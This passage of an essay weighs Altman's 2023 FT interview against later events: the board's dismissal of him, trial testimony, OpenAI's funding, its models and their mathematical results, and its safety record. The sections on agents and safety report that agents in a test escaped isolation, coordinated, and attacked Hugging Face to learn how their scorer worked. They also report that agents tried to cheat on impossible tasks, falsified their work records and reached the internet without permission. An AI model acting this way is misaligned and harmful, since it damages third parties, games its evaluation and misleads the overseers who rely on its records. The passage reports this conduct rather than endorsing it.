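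Still, OpenAI and the director who had become one of its best-known critics agreed that the board had not removed Altman to slow AI development, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

### What the witnesses said in 2026

More evidence came out in April 2026, when the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they described memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei (who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic) and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

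A month later, several of the people involved testified in Musk v. Altman. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit $150 billion and to remove both men from their posts.

Sutskever confirmed in testimony on 11 May that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also dates Sutskever's concerns to about a year before the dismissal.

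The interview was published four days before the vote, so it cannot have started concerns that were a year old. The timing also fits poorly with the Atlantic's theory, because a year before the vote was November 2022, when ChatGPT was just coming out and had not yet divided anyone. But "a year" may be approximate, and the rush after ChatGPT could easily have made existing doubts worse.

Toner's video testimony was consistent with her earlier accounts. She said a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her (Click2Houston, 2026). She described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", and Fortune (2026) quotes her as including Altman's resistance to board oversight in that pattern.

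Murati gave the most specific example. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and said she did not believe he had been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). If her account is right, this dispute was about both honesty and speed, because the false statement would have let OpenAI release a model with less scrutiny.

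Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed "misunderstandings". The witnesses against him, Sutskever and Murati, had interests of their own, since both now run competing AI companies. But Sutskever also valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a great deal by damaging the company. He said he supported Altman's return in 2023 to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, so his support doesn't show that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty.

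One detail from Sutskever's testimony supports the view that Altman's plans contributed to his removal. After the dismissal, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. If they cared only about candour, it is not obvious why they would turn to the company whose approach to safety Toner had just praised. By then, though, OpenAI was close to losing nearly all its staff, and the directors needed someone who could run it. Their first choice, Murati, is better evidence of what they originally wanted. They praised her leadership of OpenAI's research, product and safety work, and she would be an odd choice for a board whose main aim was to slow the products down.

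The trial settled none of this, because on 18 May the nine jurors found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The legal ground was a three-year statute of limitations (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to DW. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

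Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had lied to the board in 2023. The alleged lying was evidence about his character, not one of Musk's claims. Several people gave this testimony under oath, but no court has found it true or false.

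### Money the board could not supervise

A more plausible link between the fundraising and the dismissal is that the directors may have doubted they could oversee someone who was raising billions of dollars and not telling them the truth, even if they had no objection to the fundraising itself. In her 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that a board was there to provide independent oversight, not just to help the chief executive raise more money.

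This fits poorly with the fundraising Altman described to the FT, because he discussed it openly with the newspaper and it concerned a partnership the directors already knew well.

The chip venture fits much better. A chief executive who starts a company that may supply his employer has to be open about his interests, because he could end up on both sides of a deal. Ludlow and Vance reported that Altman's ambitions and side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship with the board. WilmerHale's conclusions don't quite rule this out either, since Altman's efforts to fund another company are separate from OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors.

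There is no evidence that the chip venture, Tigris, influenced the vote. Toner does not rely on it in her published explanations, and it is unclear how much the directors knew about it before they dismissed Altman. It could have made them more anxious to act, but their doubts were much older. Departures from the board may explain the timing better, because after three other directors left in 2023, four votes were enough to remove him.

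## Which of the interview's plans and expectations came true?

Most of what Altman told the FT to expect had happened by December 2026. OpenAI had raised far more money, though little of it came from Microsoft, and had released GPT-5 and several successors. Its agents could do complicated work, and its models had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. His record is worst on safety. OpenAI closed the team responsible for controlling superintelligence less than a year after announcing it, and in July 2026 hundreds of its agents attacked another company during a test.

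### Far more money, mostly from others

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, then $40 billion in March 2025 at $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). It closed a $122 billion round on 31 March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times the $86 billion it had been discussing when Altman spoke to the FT.

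He had also hoped that Microsoft would keep investing. It did, but as a minor contributor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, which leaves $12 billion for Microsoft and everyone else. A month earlier, Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) had put Microsoft's total investment at $13.8 billion, little more than the $13 billion usually reported in November 2023. Even if Microsoft had supplied all $12 billion, it would have provided less than a tenth of the money raised in the three rounds.

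Much of the $122 billion had also been promised but not yet paid. The Information reported that Amazon was paying only $15 billion at first and SoftBank was paying in three instalments. Amazon's other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to Heise's *Record Funding*.

The new money helped end the structure that had put the mission ahead of investors' returns. As Gioino explains, the $6.6 billion raised in 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no cap on profits. OpenAI made that change in October 2025. Altman had told the FT that both partners would profit "and everybody is happy", and Microsoft did gain from the partnership. The day after the new agreement, it told shareholders that it had "roughly 10Xed our investment".

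Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again in April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. Microsoft kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

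These payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. In 2023 the charity's board could have ended Microsoft's access to new models by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI, a term that was undefined. The term now appears in Amazon's contract.

OpenAI is still unprofitable, on a much larger scale than in 2023. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about 38 times the October 2023 figure, but it had not grown for two months and was 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The operating loss for the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential, and pointed to its advertising business and opportunities in cybersecurity.

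Investors have become harder to persuade. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast in January. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. It plans to go public in the first half of 2027.

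### GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost 21 months after the interview. Altman had not given a release date, and the rumour that it would appear in early 2024 was wrong. Many users disliked the new model at first, and within days OpenAI restored an older one, GPT-4o, for paying subscribers.

Specialists were more impressed. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used GPT-5 on a problem in quantum complexity theory. Its first suggestions were wrong, but he explained the mistakes and after a few rounds it produced something useful. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that GPT-5 almost certainly could not write a whole research paper, but that it "can help you get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing". This roughly fits Altman's comparison to Newton as a student, who was still working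 through problems with a professor.

GPT-6 followed in September 2026 and sold well, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did not. Huxiu reports that investor Matt Shumer, who tested it early, found it almost unusable for really complex tasks, and that developer Theo Browne published a letter explaining why he hated it. On the day of the release, Altman said the model was very clever but conceded that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use and work with. People familiar with the company's finances blamed the model for much of the stalled revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the two in its headline.

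### What the agents did

Altman correctly forecast that agents would become "more and more powerful", but he understated their business value when he called it "pretty good". Brockman told Big Technology that a member of OpenAI's communications staff connects Codex, the company's coding agent, to email and Slack to collect and summarise feedback. His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, had heard from one of Brockman's colleagues that when a user asked for help with a video, Codex wrote an add-on for the editing program and began dividing the footage into chapters. Anthropic, however, benefited more than OpenAI. By August 2026 it had pulled ahead in coding and had annualised revenue of over $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

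In July 2026 agents' increasingly complex actions became dangerous. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a known weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

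Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained properly, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. METR concluded that learning about the scorer, more than stealing answers, was the main motive for the attack. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. They also studied how to falsify the records of their work, and did so on a small scale in roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

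METR, a research group that tests AI systems, received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment for this work. Its investigators spent six days at the company and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading. They called these agents often unreliable, so the exact numbers call for some caution. The basic facts are not in dispute. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses agents tampering with its infrastructure and tasks "without a safe exit".

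OpenAI had told these agents to pass a test, and they attacked a third party to do it, without anyone tricking them. The obvious worry about agents in 2023 had instead been that an outsider would trick one into handing over a user's files.

### A faster Fourier transform

Altman said in the interview that "the biggest thing to go work on" was a system that could produce knowledge new to humanity. OpenAI's models now do this in mathematics. The company published 372 results on 6 October 2026, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called that day "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history".

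In November, OpenAI greatly improved one of those results, which concerns the Fourier transform. The transform converts a list of *N* measurements, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies that make up the sound. The obvious method takes about *N*² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published one that takes about *N* log *N*, which for a million samples means roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. Medical scanners and mobile phones use their method constantly, but nobody knew whether the log *N* factor could be avoided.

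OpenAI's October method reduced the number of steps in a Fourier transform very slightly, to about *N*(log *N*)^0.9999999999999. On 24 November the company published an almost complete answer to how many steps are needed. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the result, which uses a standard theoretical model that counts steps. Each step takes two numbers already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. OpenAI proved that a Fourier transform needs at least a constant times *N*√(log *N*) steps, and that *N*(log *N*)^(½+ε) are enough, where ε can be any positive number, however small.

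The proof that a calculation cannot be much shorter starts by supposing that one is. The table of numbers that defines the transform would then lead to a table made by adding two simple parts, one built from only a few independent rows and one that is nearly all zeros. OpenAI showed that the Fourier transform's table is too complicated for this. For the faster method, OpenAI began with a simpler, related transform that uses only plus and minus one. If a program handles many inputs together, a fairly simple polynomial gives nearly every output exactly, and the program can correct the few exceptions because their positions are known in advance.

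Both halves of the theorem have proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt them on an Apple computer and found no gaps.

The practical gain is small. For a million samples, log *N* is about 20 and √(log *N*) is about 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which the theoretical model ignores. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the 1965 method. But the result does provide the new knowledge Altman had asked for, and it concerns one of the most heavily used algorithms in the world.

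A paper on minimum spanning trees gives clearer evidence of who had the ideas. The problem is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades researchers had wanted a method that uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", meaning GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had checked and simplified the argument. Astra had been released six days earlier, and its early testers had just called it useless for complex work. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

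These results go well beyond what Altman's student Newton could do, but they differ from the mature Newton's work in two ways. People posed the problems, while Newton also found new questions to ask. Newton also understood his discoveries and could teach them, whereas almost nobody understood any of the proofs when OpenAI released its October results. Moshkovitz read a proof of a conjecture she had spent her career trying to prove. She told her husband it was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help", but she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

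### Was the missing piece found?

The ability that Altman said was missing has arrived, at least in mathematics, but it is less clear that anyone found a missing idea. Brockman's account of how OpenAI builds its models in 2026 fits Altman's picture of a language model with "a lot of other pieces on top" quite well. OpenAI first trains a language model on a huge body of data. It then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model practises solving problems and is rewarded for success, and software that gives the model tools and information.

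When Brockman says text models will "go to AGI", he includes speech and image models built on the same GPT design. He admitted to Big Technology that OpenAI could "absolutely" miss something by concentrating on one design.

In March 2026 Altman seemed to disagree with him. "I bet there is another new architecture to find," he said, one that would be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. Transformers are the kind of neural network behind GPT and its rivals. They largely replaced LSTMs, which processed text one word at a time and tended to lose information from much earlier in the text. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as an admission that scaling would not reach AGI, and contrasted it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

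But Altman doesn't say in the quotation that AGI needs the new architecture. He could believe that current architectures will lead to AGI and still bet that a new one would get there faster. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* later reported that he also defended scaling at Stanford, where he said that betting against it "feels quite misguided to me". Marcus has stronger support for his claim that Altman has not said he found the architecture.

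At Stanford, Altman also said that language models were clearly "capable of figuring out new knowledge" but "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that call for a lot of judgment. This weakness matters because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, much of which consists of long tasks whose results no proof checker can verify. In 2023 Altman thought discovery was the hard part, but it has turned out to be easier for these systems than running a long project sensibly.

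### Safety

Altman told the FT that OpenAI would make AGI and "figure out how to make it safe". Its main programme for making AGI safe, the Superalignment team, lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Many dozens of employees continued safety research elsewhere in OpenAI, but *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the company had failed to give the Superalignment team the 20% share of compute it had promised.

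OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. Its tax filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, replaced the aim of AI that "safely benefits humanity" with ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, the Tufts scholar who noticed the change, wrote that it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and it still describes safety as part of its mission online.

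The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. According to the year-by-year list in Gioino, the word had been there only since the 2022 filing, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI in some form. OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which reflects a real change in the company, since it now has shareholders with uncapped profits. How OpenAI treats its models is better evidence about safety than the removal of either phrase.

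Altman told the FT that predicting a model's abilities before training it was important for safety. OpenAI does not seem to have managed this with Astra. In August 2026 its researchers found that the model, then unreleased, might be capable of more advanced cyberattacks. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI judged the model may have reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards. OpenAI measured the dangerous ability in time to delay a release, which is useful, but Altman had wanted to predict such abilities before training.

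OpenAI did slow down. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped testing models for two weeks, paid for more AI systems to monitor its agents, and kept some of its largest planned training runs on hold. Altman told TIME that month that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". In the same interview he admitted to "some missteps", but the rest of the sentence, quoted by ThePrint, shows that he meant product direction and falling behind in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, rather than the break-in.

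In September Altman told Axios that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He argued for caution more because models were improving so fast than because of what had happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI still released GPT-6 that month. At the end of September it paused training of its latest models again, and disclosed that agents had reached the public internet without permission, the first such case since it had introduced new precautions.

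Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was on the defensive. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he called the hacks accidents and traced the known cases to a few experimental models and a flawed testing procedure that OpenAI had since dropped. He said OpenAI now monitored every training run and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety. The Australian government complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system.

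On 18 November, the day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI acknowledged that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now relies more on monitoring the models' behaviour. That is a sensible response to July's failure, but it depends on the monitors noticing problems in time and on agents keeping accurate records, and some agents had already learned to falsify theirs.
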